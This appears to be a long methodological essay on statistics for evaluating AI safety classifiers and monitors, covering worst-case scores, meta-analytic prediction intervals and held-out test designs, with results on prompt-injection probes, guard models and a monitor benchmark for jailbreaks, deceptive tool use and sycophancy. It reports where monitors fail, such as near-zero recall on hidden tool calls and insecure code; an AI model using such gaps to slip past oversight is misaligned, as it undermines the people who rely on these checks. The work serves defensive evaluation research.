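In one example from Sagawa and colleagues, a classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most of the waterbirds in its training photographs are on water, so it does badly on the few that are on land. They found that changing the training objective was not enough for large networks, because these can fit every training example, which leaves almost no training loss in any group. Worst-group accuracy rose substantially once they also kept the networks from fitting the training data too closely.

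WILDS (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts between training and test data, made such measures part of standard evaluation. One of its tasks, detecting toxic online comments, is close to safety classification. The main score for this task is the lowest accuracy across groups of comments, defined by whether they are toxic and which demographic identity they mention. For product reviews, WILDS uses the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

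Group DRO needs training examples from the weak group, and a held-out task by definition has none. Fomin tried several simpler ways of reweighting the training data, such as giving more weight to small datasets or rare attack categories. These methods lowered overall accuracy on held-out datasets by 0.5 to 1.0 points.

Several recent papers on guard models break down their results finely enough to show a worst case. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests models against the policies of particular institutions, and *ExpGuard* (2026) covers finance, medicine and law. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, compare 33 monitoring systems, and *HaloGuard 1.0* divides its results by language group. Here is one classifier from each, with MD-Judge for comparison:

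| Source | Classifier and groups | Measure | Overall (%) | Lowest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| *Poly-Guard* | LLM Guard, six risks in a university's policy | Recall | 77.5 | 32.3 |
| *ExpGuard* | Llama Guard 3, prompts in three professions | Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| Harsh and colleagues | MD-Judge, eight harms | Recall | 70.9 | 43.1 |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* | Smaller HaloGuard, language groups | F1 | 86.1 | 66.2 |
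| Waibl and colleagues | Qwen3Guard, ten harms in responses | Recall | 95.8 | 84 |

Most of these groups are parts of one benchmark, and the models may have trained on similar material, so the groups are not strictly held-out tasks. The low results have different causes. HaloGuard misses few unsafe prompts in its weakest language group, but it flags about two thirds of the safe ones. These false alarms don't help an attacker, though they would harm ordinary users. LLM Guard flags none of the safe texts in its weakest category but misses many unsafe ones, so a lower threshold there might catch more of them.

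A low score can also reflect a flaw in the test set. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), five models of very different sizes all have an F1 between 0.29 and 0.42 on the same three of seven categories. The paper attributes these scores to the category definitions rather than the models. However, low scores across all models are only weak evidence of a flawed test, because a sound test can be hard for every model. If every method does badly on the same task, researchers should check its labels before drawing conclusions about the methods.

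### Why the minimum falls as tasks are added

The lowest score tends to fall as a benchmark grows, even if every task is equally hard. Each additional test set is another chance for an unlucky result. If the scores on k tasks vary independently around a mean μ, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then

expected minimum = μ − c_k × s, where c_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. A University of Washington table gives c_k for up to 39 observations. For 50 observations, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an expected distance of 4.498 standard deviations between the highest and lowest values, and c_50 is half of that, or 2.249.

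The last column below applies these values to an imaginary monitor with a true recall of 70% on every task. Each task has 100 unsafe conversations, so s is about 4.6 points.

| Number of tasks | c_k | Expected lowest recall (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.16 | 64.7 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 63.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 62.9 |
| 17 | 1.79 | 61.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 61.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 59.7 |

If one paper tests this monitor on 50 tasks and another tests it on five, the first will typically report a worst case five points lower. A reader who compares the two figures might conclude that the second paper had a better monitor.

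Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes s larger and the fall steeper. The larger benchmark's lower minimum then partly reflects real weaknesses that the smaller benchmark missed, so comparing the minimums would make a classifier look worse for having been tested more thoroughly.

Fomin's results show how large the effect can be. The standard probe's lowest accuracy across all 17 datasets is 42.8%. If he had chosen only seven of them at random, the lowest accuracy would have been 54.4% on average. With five, it would have been 58.9%. The same calculation can make the lowest scores from two papers more comparable by reducing the larger benchmark to the size of the smaller one, but it doesn't correct for one benchmark having harder tasks.

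The minimum also comes from a single test set, often a small one, because small sets produce more extreme results by chance. HarmBench is the smallest of Fomin's 17 sets. The response test of Waibl and colleagues has 100 harmful examples in each of ten categories. Ministral 3B and Qwen3Guard have almost the same average recall on it, at 96.1% and 95.8%. Ministral's lowest category is at 93%, which is about what chance would produce if it were equally good at all ten. Qwen3Guard's lowest is at 84%, with a 95% interval from 76% to 90%, which is far too low to be chance and shows a real weakness in that category. But Ministral also flags 6.9% of the harmless responses, while Qwen3Guard flags none.

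One remedy is to retest the weakest task on fresh examples. The new score will usually be somewhat higher, because the first one probably reflected both a hard task and bad luck. Unlike the original minimum, the new score is an unbiased estimate of how well the classifier does on that task.

### Quantiles, floors and the worst fifth

Other summaries also describe the low end of a table but depend less on one result. The next table applies several of them to the three probes that Fomin compared, using accuracy on all 17 held-out datasets:

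| Summary | Standard probe | Neural network | Autoencoder probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean (%) | 80.6 | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| Lowest (%) | 42.8 | 44.8 | 26.1 |
| 20th percentile (%) | 69.1 | 60.1 | 58.4 |
| Average of the worst fifth (%) | 53.9 | 45.4 | 34.7 |
| Datasets below 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Datasets below 60% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The neural network ranks first only when the methods are compared by their lowest score. Its three worst results are all around 45%, while the standard probe has only one result that low.

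The 20th percentile here is the fourth-lowest of the 17 scores. A quantile approaches a fixed value as a benchmark grows, while the minimum keeps falling. But a quantile does not depend on how bad the results below it are. The standard probe's accuracy on HarmBench could drop to zero without changing the probe's 20th percentile.

The average of the worst fifth includes those results. A fifth of 17 is 3.4, so the table uses the lowest three. If scores vary normally, this average is 1.16 standard deviations below the mean with five tasks, 1.27 with ten and 1.33 with 20, and it never falls further than 1.40. Papers with different numbers of tasks are therefore much easier to compare on this measure than on the minimum, if their tasks are similar. With five tasks, however, the two measures are the same, because the worst fifth is a single task.

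Counting the tasks below a stated floor is easier to explain, and dividing that count by the number of tasks makes benchmarks of different sizes comparable. With a floor of 50% recall, the guard model falls below the floor on six of MOOD's seven tasks, upgrade A on three and upgrade B on four. With a floor of 20%, all three monitors fall below it on the same three tasks: the two tool-deception sets and insecure code. Together, the two counts show that the upgrades help but still leave those three tasks with almost no protection. Like a minimum gain, the floor should be set in advance, based on how much recall the application needs.

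*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) evaluates coding agents that speed up scientific programs, using both a mean and a count of the tasks on which an agent reaches a floor. The floor is making the program at least 1.25 times as fast. Unmodified programs measured between 0.92 and 1.02 times their original speed, so noise alone would rarely reach this floor. The GPT-6.1 Terra agent reached it on 24 of 32 tasks and the Kimi K3 agent on 22, but the Kimi K3 agent saved more running time on average.

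Some averages behave almost like a minimum. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark of 498 coding tasks whose scoring rule gives the ten worst tasks between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a submission's score. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for bad results, six of eight submissions changed rank. A harmonic mean of recall would have a similar effect on MOOD, because the guard model's 0% on insecure code would reduce its score to zero.

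### A rule against regressions

A developer might require that a new classifier do no worse than the old one on any task. Applied strictly, this rule rejects many real improvements. Suppose a method truly gains one standard error on every task. With seven tasks, it will still show a loss on at least one about 70% of the time, and with 17 tasks about 95% of the time.

For example, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, a guard model that replaces written reasoning with internal computation. It compares the model with ARBITER, which writes its reasoning out, on 14 categories of unsafe prompts. LR-Guard has the same F1 in nine categories, a higher F1 in three and a slightly lower F1 in two. ARBITER's paper, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), reports F1 scores from 86.6%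 to 100% across the categories. A rule that rejects a model for a lower score in any category would reject LR-Guard, although a few prompts might account for both differences.

A better rule would allow for noise. It could reject a method only if a loss is too large to plausibly be chance, after correcting for the number of tasks. With 17 tasks, the loss would have to exceed about 2.75 standard errors. If we treat the two probes' results as independent, Fomin's neural network clearly fails on LLMail, yanismiraoui and BIPIA, and its loss on the Enron emails is right at the limit. Upgrade A passes on MOOD.

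This version has a weakness of its own, because a small test set can hide a large loss. Drug trials deal with the same problem by putting the burden of proof on the new treatment. The researchers state the largest loss they would accept, then check whether the data rule out anything worse. For classifiers, the condition on each task would be

δ_i − 1.64 × s_i > −m,

where s_i is the standard error of the gain and m is the largest acceptable loss. No correction for the number of tasks is necessary, since the method has to pass on all of them. Upgrade A's gain on hidden tool calls is −0.6 with a standard error of about 0.6, so the left side is about −1.5. It passes if the developer accepts a loss of two points but fails if the limit is one.

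Small test sets make this rule hard to pass. With a two-point limit and MOOD's 583 jailbreaks, a new monitor exactly as good as the guard model would usually fail. The test set would need about 3,400 jailbreaks to give that monitor an even chance of passing, or fewer if the analysis compared the two monitors' results on each conversation.

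## The spread of gains and what to expect on a new task

A monitor may next face a kind of failure that no benchmark covers. To judge how much a new monitor would help on such failures, a developer needs to know both the average gain and how much gains vary across tasks. Upgrade A's gains on MOOD range from −0.6 to +23.7 points, so its mean of 7.9 is a poor guess for any single task. Medical researchers have the same problem when trials of one treatment disagree, and they usually describe the results with a random-effects model.

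### The random-effects model

Each task has a true gain θ_i, which is what an unlimited supply of test conversations would show. The model splits this into the average true gain μ and a deviation u_i that belongs to the task:

θ_i = μ + u_i, where u_i ~ N(0, τ²).

A real test set is limited, so the observed gain also contains a sampling error e_i:

δ_i = μ + u_i + e_i, where e_i ~ N(0, s_i²).

N(0, τ²) is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation τ. If μ is 7 points and one task has a deviation of +5, its true gain is 12 points, but the gain measured on a sample of conversations might be 13.5 by chance.

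Adding conversations to each test set shrinks s_i but doesn't change τ, because τ reflects real differences between tasks. A researcher has to add tasks to learn more about τ.

### Estimating τ

The observed gains vary more than the true ones because they include sampling error. The simplest estimate of τ therefore subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the observed gains:

τ² ≈ variance of the δ_i − average of the s_i².

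For upgrade A this gives 80.4 − 2.4 = 78.0, so τ is about 8.8 points. For upgrade B it gives 34.8 − 2.6 = 32.2, so τ is about 5.7 points. The s_i are again calculated as if the two monitors' results on each task were independent. The raw standard deviations, 9.0 and 5.9, are only slightly larger than τ because MOOD's test sets have hundreds or thousands of conversations each.

Meta-analysis programs mostly use other estimators. The oldest common one, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts from Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distances of the gains from their inverse-variance mean M_w:

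Q = Σ (δ_i − M_w)² / s_i².

If all the true gains were equal, Q would be about k − 1, the number of tasks minus one. The estimator converts any excess into a variance:

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (S_1 − S_2/S_1), where S_1 = Σ 1/s_i² and S_2 = Σ 1/s_i⁴.

If the result is negative, it becomes zero. A newer method, restricted maximum likelihood or REML, adjusts τ and the weights in turn until they agree. These are the estimates for MOOD:

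| Estimate of the spread (points) | Upgrade A | Upgrade B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw standard deviation | 9.0 | 5.9 |
| After subtracting the average sampling variance | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| REML | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| DerSimonian and Laird | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The estimate in the last row is far too low for gains that range over 24 points. Q weights tasks by inverse variance, which for upgrade A gives insecure code and missing tools more than 90% of the total weight. The gains on those two tasks are close together, and the tasks with large and varied gains have little effect on the estimate.

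Until 2024 this was the only method in RevMan, the program Cochrane's reviewers use for their analyses. REML is now the default, according to Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, another chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviews of treatments. They report that the choice of method can change the estimated variation substantially but seldom changes the average effect much. A paper that reports τ for a set of classifier results should therefore name the estimator, especially if some scores are near 0% or 100%.

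### Why I² is close to 100%

Many meta-analyses report I² instead of τ. It is the share of the variance in the observed effects that comes from real differences:

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²) × 100%,

where s² is a typical sampling variance. With the averages above, I² is 97% for upgrade A and 93% for upgrade B. By the usual conventions both are very high, but the figures say little about how far apart the gains are. The next table shows I² for imaginary methods with recall near 50%:

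| True spread τ (points) | Conversations per task | I² |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,000 | 29% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 95% |
| 9 | 50 | 45% |
| 9 | 2,000 | 97% |

I² depends on the size of the test sets as well as on how much the gains vary, so a method whose gains barely vary can have an I² of 95%, while one whose gains vary by nine points can have an I² of 45%. In *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues (2016) warn that very large trials can produce a high I² from tiny differences. Tests of safety classifiers often resemble very large trials, because a researcher can easily generate thousands of test conversations.

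Tong, in *Computing the absolute measure of heterogeneity in meta-analysis*, offers a calculator for a replacement that does not depend on sample size. It also runs from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show whether gains differ by two points or twenty. τ in percentage points is more useful for that.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval for μ shows how precisely the tasks pin down the average true gain. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true gain on one new task. If M is the mean of the observed gains and SE is its standard error, the 95% intervals are

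confidence interval: M ± t × SE

prediction interval: M ± t × √(τ² + SE²),

where t comes from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With seven tasks it is 2.447. Adding tasks eventually shrinks the confidence interval to a point, but the prediction interval never becomes much narrower than 1.96τ on either side of the mean.

For MOOD, we can weight the tasks equally and use the raw standard deviation of the gains for τ. Upgrade A's standard error is then 9.0/√7 = 3.4 points, and the calculation is

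confidence interval: 7.9 ± 2.447 × 3.4

prediction interval: 7.9 ± 2.447 × √(9.0² + 3.4²).

With unrounded figures, the results for both upgrades are:

| Upgrade | Mean gain | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | +7.9 | −0.4 to 16.2 | −15.6 to 31.3 |
| B | +6.8 | 1.3 to 12.3 | −8.6 to 22.2 |

B has the smaller mean, but there is stronger evidence that its average gain is above zero, because its gains vary less. If these prediction intervals are right, either upgrade might still lower recall on a new kind of failure.

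Because both upgrades were tested on the same tasks, it is better to compare them by subtracting B's gain from A's on each task and computing a confidence interval for the average difference. That interval runs from −3.1 to 5.2 points, so the MOOD results don't show which upgrade is better on average. The two upgrades' separate confidence intervals also overlap, but that overlap is not a good basis for comparing them.

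These calculations are approximate. The raw standard deviation slightly overstates τ, and correcting this would give prediction intervals of −15.3 to 31.0 for A and −8.1 to 21.7 for B. The s_i leave out noise in the thresholds, although that noise would shift all seven gains together. The formulas also assume that the tasks are independent draws from one population, which is doubtful for the two test sets about deceptive tool use. Some older papers use k − 2 degrees of freedom, which would make the prediction intervals here about 5% wider.

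In medicine, the two intervals often lead to different conclusions. IntHout and colleagues examined 479 Cochrane meta-analyses in which the average effect was statistically significant and the estimated variation between studies was above zero. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included zero. In 20.3%, it included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction. Where I² was above 60%, only five of 206 meta-analyses had a prediction interval that excluded zero.

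One example from IntHout and colleagues has seven trials, as many as MOOD has held-out tasks. The trials tested steroids for nasal polyps, and negative numbers mean fewer symptoms than with a placebo. The average effect was −0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07 and a prediction interval from −1.60 to 0.58. The estimated probability that steroids would have no benefit or do harm in a new setting was 14.7%.

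### The share of tasks above a threshold

The mean and the breadth of an improvement are two properties of one distribution. Given μ and τ, a researcher can work out what share of true gains lies above any threshold. Mathur and VanderWeele, in *New metrics for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, propose that meta-analyses routinely report this share for the smallest effect that matters, along with the share beyond a threshold in the opposite direction. If the true gains are normally distributed, the share above a threshold q is

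Φ((μ − q)/τ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For q = 0 this is Φ(μ/τ), so breadth depends on how large the average is compared with the spread. Here are the shares for MOOD, again with the raw standard deviations, beside the actual counts:

| True gain of at least | A, normal model | A, observed | B, normal model | B, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
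| 0 points | 81% | 6 of 7 | 88% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 point | 78% | 4 of 7 | 84% | 7 of 7 |
| 5 points | 63% | 4 of 7 | 62% | 4 of 7 |
| 10 points | 41% | 3 of 7 | 29% | 2 of 7 |

The model reproduces the finding that upgrade B improves a larger share of tasks than A despite A's higher mean gain, because A's gains vary so widely that more of them fall below zero. The two upgrades are equally likely to produce a gain of at least about 4.7 points on a new task. On this measure, B is the better choice for a developer who would accept a smaller gain, while A is better for one who needs at least ten points.

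These shares are calculated as if μ and τ were known. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) allows for some of the uncertainty by calculating the share from the same t-distribution as the prediction interval. On MOOD, this lowers the share above zero to 78% for A and 84% for B.

A larger problem is that seven tasks let us estimate τ only roughly. If sampling error is negligible and the gains are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ is 5.8 to 19.7 points for A and 3.8 to 13.0 for B. With A's mean held at 7.9, the share of tasks on which A helps could be anywhere from 66% to 91%. The intervals for τ overlap so much that B's narrower spread could be due to chance.

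Even 22 trials leave some doubt about how often an effect will be helpful or harmful. In an example from Siemens and colleagues, exercise programmes for heart failure patients should bring a worthwhile improvement in quality of life in 65% of comparable studies and a deterioration of similar size in 2.6%. Across the confidence interval for τ², the first figure ranges from 61% to 74%, which is tolerable, but the second ranges from 0.1% to 9.1%. Shares in the tail are much more sensitive to τ than shares near the middle, and for a safety classifier the tail contains the tasks where an upgrade does harm.

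Siemens and colleagues suggest that five studies may be enough if the question is narrow and the studies are large and similar. For broader questions, they prefer at least ten. A benchmark that ranges from jailbreaks to flattery addresses a broad question, so seven tasks are fewer than they would recommend.

### Shares without a bell curve

A later paper, Mathur and VanderWeele, in *Robust metrics and sensitivity analyses for meta-analyses of heterogeneous effects*, drops the assumption that true effects follow a normal distribution. The method starts by moving each observed gain towards the mean, and it moves the noisiest gains furthest:

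calibrated gain = M + √(τ² / (τ² + s_i²)) × (δ_i − M).

Calibrating the gains removes the variation that sampling error adds. The researcher then calculates the share of tasks with calibrated gains above the threshold, and resamples the tasks to get a confidence interval for that share.

The calibration changes little on MOOD. Upgrade A's largest gain, on jailbreaks, falls from 23.7 to 23.0 points, and no gain from either upgrade crosses zero or five points. The shares above zero therefore still match the plain counts, 6/7 and 7/7. When test sets are large, the share of tasks that improved is already a reasonable estimate of the share of true gains above zero, and it doesn't assume a bell curve. Calibration matters more when test sets are small, because noise can then push many gains across the threshold. It doesn't make up for having few tasks, and resampling still fails when every task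 has improved.

Fomin's results show that the normal model can be badly wrong, even with 17 datasets. His neural network has a mean gain of −0.9 points over the standard probe, with a standard deviation of 7.4. Under the normal model, the network should beat the standard probe on 45% of datasets, but it did so on 11 of the 17, or 65%. The 25.6-point loss on LLMail lowers the mean and widens the spread, so the model predicts many more losses than occurred. The 95% prediction interval, from −17.0 to 15.3, still excludes the LLMail loss, even though that loss was used to calculate it.

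### Testing the intervals

Statisticians check a prediction interval by inventing a distribution of true effects, simulating studies from it, computing the interval and measuring how much of the distribution it covers. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues did this for 3,024 combinations of conditions in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (2026). In one combination, with seven studies and an I² of about 71%, most of the methods tested produced 95% intervals that covered only 80% to 90% of the true effects on average.

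Coverage in that scenario was skewed around the average. With most of the standard methods, at least half of the intervals covered 98% or more of the true effects, and a minority covered far less. A single published interval is therefore quite likely to be too wide, with a smaller chance of being far too narrow. The reader can't tell which from the interval alone.

*Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa, 2018) attributes the poor average coverage to the usual formula's treatment of a single estimate of τ as the true value. The t-distribution only partly corrects for this. The paper's alternative method draws thousands of plausible values of τ, simulates a new effect for each, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of those effects. In the seven-study scenario of Mátrai and colleagues, this method's average coverage was 94%, but coverage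 varied as much between individual intervals as it did with the usual formula.

Sampling error is a small part of the variation on MOOD, so the usual formula should do better there. If the gains were normally distributed, the formula would give almost the same interval as the textbook one for one more draw from that distribution, which covers exactly 95% on average.

But upgrade A's gains look more like two groups than one bell curve. They lie between −0.6 and +0.6 points on missing tools, hidden tool calls and insecure code, and between 7.0 and 23.7 on the other four tasks. Mátrai and colleagues found that average coverage barely changed when the true effects came from a distribution with two peaks. However, an interval can describe such a distribution badly even when it covers enough of it.

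Siemens and colleagues describe a practical check from their co-author Borenstein. If a prediction interval includes both benefit and harm, some of the studies should show clear evidence of each. Neither upgrade passes this check on MOOD. A's interval extends to a loss of 15.6 points, but its only observed loss is 0.6 points and could easily be chance, while B has no losses. About a third of A's interval lies below its worst result. Some of the losses in the interval are impossible on tasks like hidden tool calls, where the guard model catches only 2.8% and so can lose at most 2.8 points.

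Changing the scale would not fix this. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against combining differences in percentage points, because relative measures such as odds ratios tend to be more consistent from trial to trial. But on MOOD, upgrade B's gains in log odds range from 0.16 on sycophancy to infinity on insecure code.

We can also make a prediction without assuming a particular shape for the distribution of gains. If the new task comes from the same population as the other seven, and we ignore sampling error, its gain is equally likely to have any rank among the eight. It therefore has a 6/8, or 75%, chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the original seven gains. That range is −0.6 to 23.7 points for upgrade A and 1.8 to 18.4 for B. The chance of a result below the range is one in eight. A benchmark would need 39 tasks for the range to have a 95% chance of containing the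 new gain.

This is a simple case of conformal prediction, which rules out values for a new result only if they would stand out from the earlier ones. Kaul and Gordon (2024), in *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data*, extend the idea to trials with sampling error. Their method also accounts for each trial's features, such as the dose or the patients' age, and can use less reliable data to narrow the intervals without losing their guarantee. Kaul and Gordon say the method can work with a few large trials but not with a few small ones. Classifier benchmarks mostly resemble a few large trials, though seven tasks would still be too few for a 95% interval.

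For a developer choosing between A and B, the 75% ranges are probably the less misleading summary. The 95% prediction intervals are useful mainly as a warning that results from seven tasks cannot rule out a loss on the eighth.

### Explaining the spread

A wide spread is less of a problem if a developer can tell in advance which tasks will have large gains. Subgroup analysis compares the average gains of different groups of tasks. One natural grouping, from Feng and colleagues, separates test sets with unfamiliar prompts from those with familiar prompts but strange responses. Tasks can also be grouped by how much the guard model catches alone, which is less than 3% on the three tasks where upgrade A hardly helps and at least 37% on the other four.

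| Group of tasks | Tasks | Mean gain of A | Standard deviation within the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unfamiliar prompts | 4 | +6.0 | 11.8 |
| Strange responses | 3 | +10.4 | 3.7 |
| Guard model's recall under 3% | 3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Guard model's recall 37% or more | 4 | +13.8 | 7.3 |

The first split explains little. The group means differ by 4.5 points, with a standard error of 6.3, and jailbreaks are in the same group as three tasks on which upgrade A produces almost no gain. Splitting the tasks by the guard model's recall gives a difference of 13.7 points, with a standard error of 3.7, which looks like strong evidence.

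That standard error is misleading, because the division was chosen after seeing the gains. Seven tasks can be split into two groups in 63 ways, and some of those splits will show a large difference by chance. Deeks and colleagues warn that false positives multiply quickly as researchers try more subgroups. The pattern has some independent support, because upgrade A helped on the same four tasks, and hardly at all on the other three, with all six base models. Those tests reused the same seven test sets, so they show that the difference between these tasks is real but not that low recall would predict a small gain on an eighth task.

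Deeks and colleagues also describe the common mistake of concluding that two subgroups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. The second subgroup may simply have less data. The right test compares the two average effects directly.

Splitting the tasks also leaves fewer in each group. For a new task on which the guard model has reasonable recall, the four tasks in the last row give a 95% prediction interval from −12.1 to 39.6 points. This interval is wider than the one from all seven tasks, even though the gains in this group vary less.

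Meta-regression is the more general method. As the formulas in *What are we modeling* (2025) show, it replaces the single average μ with a prediction based on features of each study. With one feature x_i, the model becomes

θ_i ~ N(β_0 + β_1x_i, τ²),

where β_1 is the change in the expected gain for each unit of x, and τ is now the spread that the feature leaves unexplained.

An unweighted straight-line fit of upgrade A's gains against the guard model's recall has a slope of 1.6 points for every ten points of recall (95% interval −1.0 to 4.3), and it only reduces the unexplained spread from 9.0 to 8.0 points. A straight line fits poorly because the gains rise and then fall. They are near zero where the guard model catches nothing, largest on jailbreaks, where it catches about half, and smaller on the controlling set, where it already catches 83%.

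The guard model's recall has other problems as a feature for predicting the gain. The gain is calculated from it, so a sample that happens to make the guard model look worse also makes the upgrade look better. A developer also cannot know the recall on a failure that nobody has collected yet. Features that a developer can guess beforehand would be more useful. Examples are whether the failure involves a tool call and how much of the conversation looks unusual, which matters for the perplexity detector. A benchmark built to test such features would need several tasks of each kind.

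### Small averages and large changes

The spread matters most when the mean is near zero, because a method with a small average change may do almost nothing, or it may help greatly on some tasks and do great harm on others. Fomin encountered this problem when he tried to improve his probes' accuracy on held-out datasets.

He suspected that the probes were partly learning to recognize datasets instead of attacks. A simple classifier could tell from the same activations which dataset a text came from, with 89% accuracy. He therefore tried seven remedies, mostly standard ones for classifiers that have to work on unfamiliar kinds of data:

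| Remedy | How it works | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---:|
| Removing shortcut features | Deletes 22 features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets | +0.7 |
| Adversarial training | Penalizes the classifier if a second network can tell which dataset a text came from | +0.4 |
| Class balancing | Evens out the weight of safe and malicious examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Reweighting by dataset size, mild version | Gives small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
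| Reweighting by attack category | Gives rare categories more weight | −0.8 |
| Reweighting by dataset size, full version | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The first remedy used activations from Gemma 3 27B, and the others used activations from Llama-3.1-8B. None of them changed the average much, but adversarial training raised accuracy by about 13 points on BIPIA and lowered it by about 9 on Mosscap. Fomin found no settings that both raised the average and gave stable results across repeated training runs.

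Subspace projection had the most extreme effects. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset, then removed the 16 activation directions it relied on most before training the probe. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on the LLMail attacks and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Based on the standard probe's scores, accuracy would have gone from 71% to about 93% on LLMail and from 99% to about 65% on InjecAgent. These two results alone imply a standard deviation of at least 9.9 points across the changes on all 17 datasets.

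The average obscures InjecAgent's drop even more if it weights datasets by size, as most of Fomin's overall accuracies do. InjecAgent supplies only 1% of the examples, so its 34-point fall lowers the average by about 0.3 points. LLMail supplies almost 10%, and its improvement raises the average by 2 points. The remaining datasets must then have lowered it by another 3.4 points in total.

Fomin removed ten random sets of 16 directions to check whether deleting any 16 would have had a similar effect. The average change was −0.02 points, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the original 16 directions contained information the probe used. They also accounted for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, against 0.4% expected by chance. Fomin concludes that the signals for dataset and danger partly overlap, and that removing the dataset signal moves errors from some datasets to others.

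Deeks and colleagues call this kind of reversal, where a treatment helps one group and harms another, a qualitative interaction. They describe it as rare in medicine, but Fomin's results suggest that it may be less rare among changes to safety classifiers. Subspace projection might be a large improvement for a company that screens incoming email, but it could remove much of the protection against injected instructions for one that runs agents with tools.

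## What to hold out: a dataset, a task family or a domain

All the summaries so far take the rows of the results table as given, but how much a row can show depends on what the researcher kept out of training. A company can withhold one collection of jailbreaks and train on the rest to test whether a classifier will cope with another collection. If the company wants to know whether the classifier will cope with a kind of attack that is missing from the training data, it has to withhold every example of some kind of attack.

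Whatever the researcher withholds, something related usually stays in the training data and can help the classifier on the test:

| Withheld | What can still leak from training | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | Authors, formatting, phrasing, near-copies | It works on more text from the same collections |
| A dataset | Sibling datasets with the same attacks or sources | It works on a new collection of a familiar kind of harm |
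| A task family | Harmless text, formats and safety policies shared with other families | It works on a new kind of harm in a familiar setting |
| A domain | The same harms and attacks in other settings | It works on familiar kinds of harm in a new setting |

Sibling datasets can be very closely related, as Gandalf and Mosscap were before Fomin merged them. He searched his benchmark for text shared between datasets and found a duplicate rate of 10.5%, all of it from prompts shared among the benign datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing doesn't eliminate this leak, although Fomin writes that it does. If the same question appears in Dolly and OpenOrca, withholding Dolly leaves a copy in the training data.

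A domain differs from a task family in more than size. *PolyGuard* presents a dataset built from real institutions' safety guidelines in eight domains, including finance, law and code generation, and notes that the same category of risk can have different implications in different domains. A classifier trained on seven of them would already have seen most kinds of harm in the eighth, though perhaps under different rules. The same procedure produced the text for all eight domains, so the classifier could also have learned its style from the other seven. A claim that a classifier works on new harms in new settings requires holding out harm categories and domains at the same time.

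Some tests hold out only the attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a detector of attempts to extract a model's system prompt, and tests it on four families of attack, leaving each out of training in turn. Mean recall is 99.98% with no false positives. But the harmless prompts for training and testing are random splits of one collection, so AdvGuard could score this well by learning to recognize that collection and flagging everything else. The result is strong evidence that AdvGuard detects new attacks among familiar harmless prompts, but it is little evidence of how often AdvGuard would flag other harmless prompts.

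The opposite leak occurs when a researcher holds out a type of attack but not the dataset it comes from. Fomin says TaskTracker, an earlier probe for prompt injection, has this limitation.

### Precedents in language and image research

These designs come from outside safety research. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google used one in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced the model FLAN. They wanted to show that training a model to follow instructions on many tasks helps it with tasks it has never seen. They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). To test the model on inference, they trained a version without any of the inference datasets, and they did the same for other clusters.

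Different task clusters can be closely related. Recognizing a paraphrase is much like deciding whether two sentences imply each other, so Wei and colleagues also removed the paraphrase cluster when they tested inference, and the inference cluster when they tested paraphrase. They withheld data by cluster but reported results by dataset, and FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released in 2020, did something similar for images. One of its collections shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A researcher trains a classifier on three of the styles and tests it on the fourth. Only the style changes, so the test measures transfer to a new domain, not a new task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ordinary training, carefully done, matched the specialized methods for this problem. Fomin also got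 disappointing results when he tried to improve his probes with such methods.

### From random examples to whole datasets

Fomin's main result compares five-fold cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing for probes on four models:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, one dataset withheld | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
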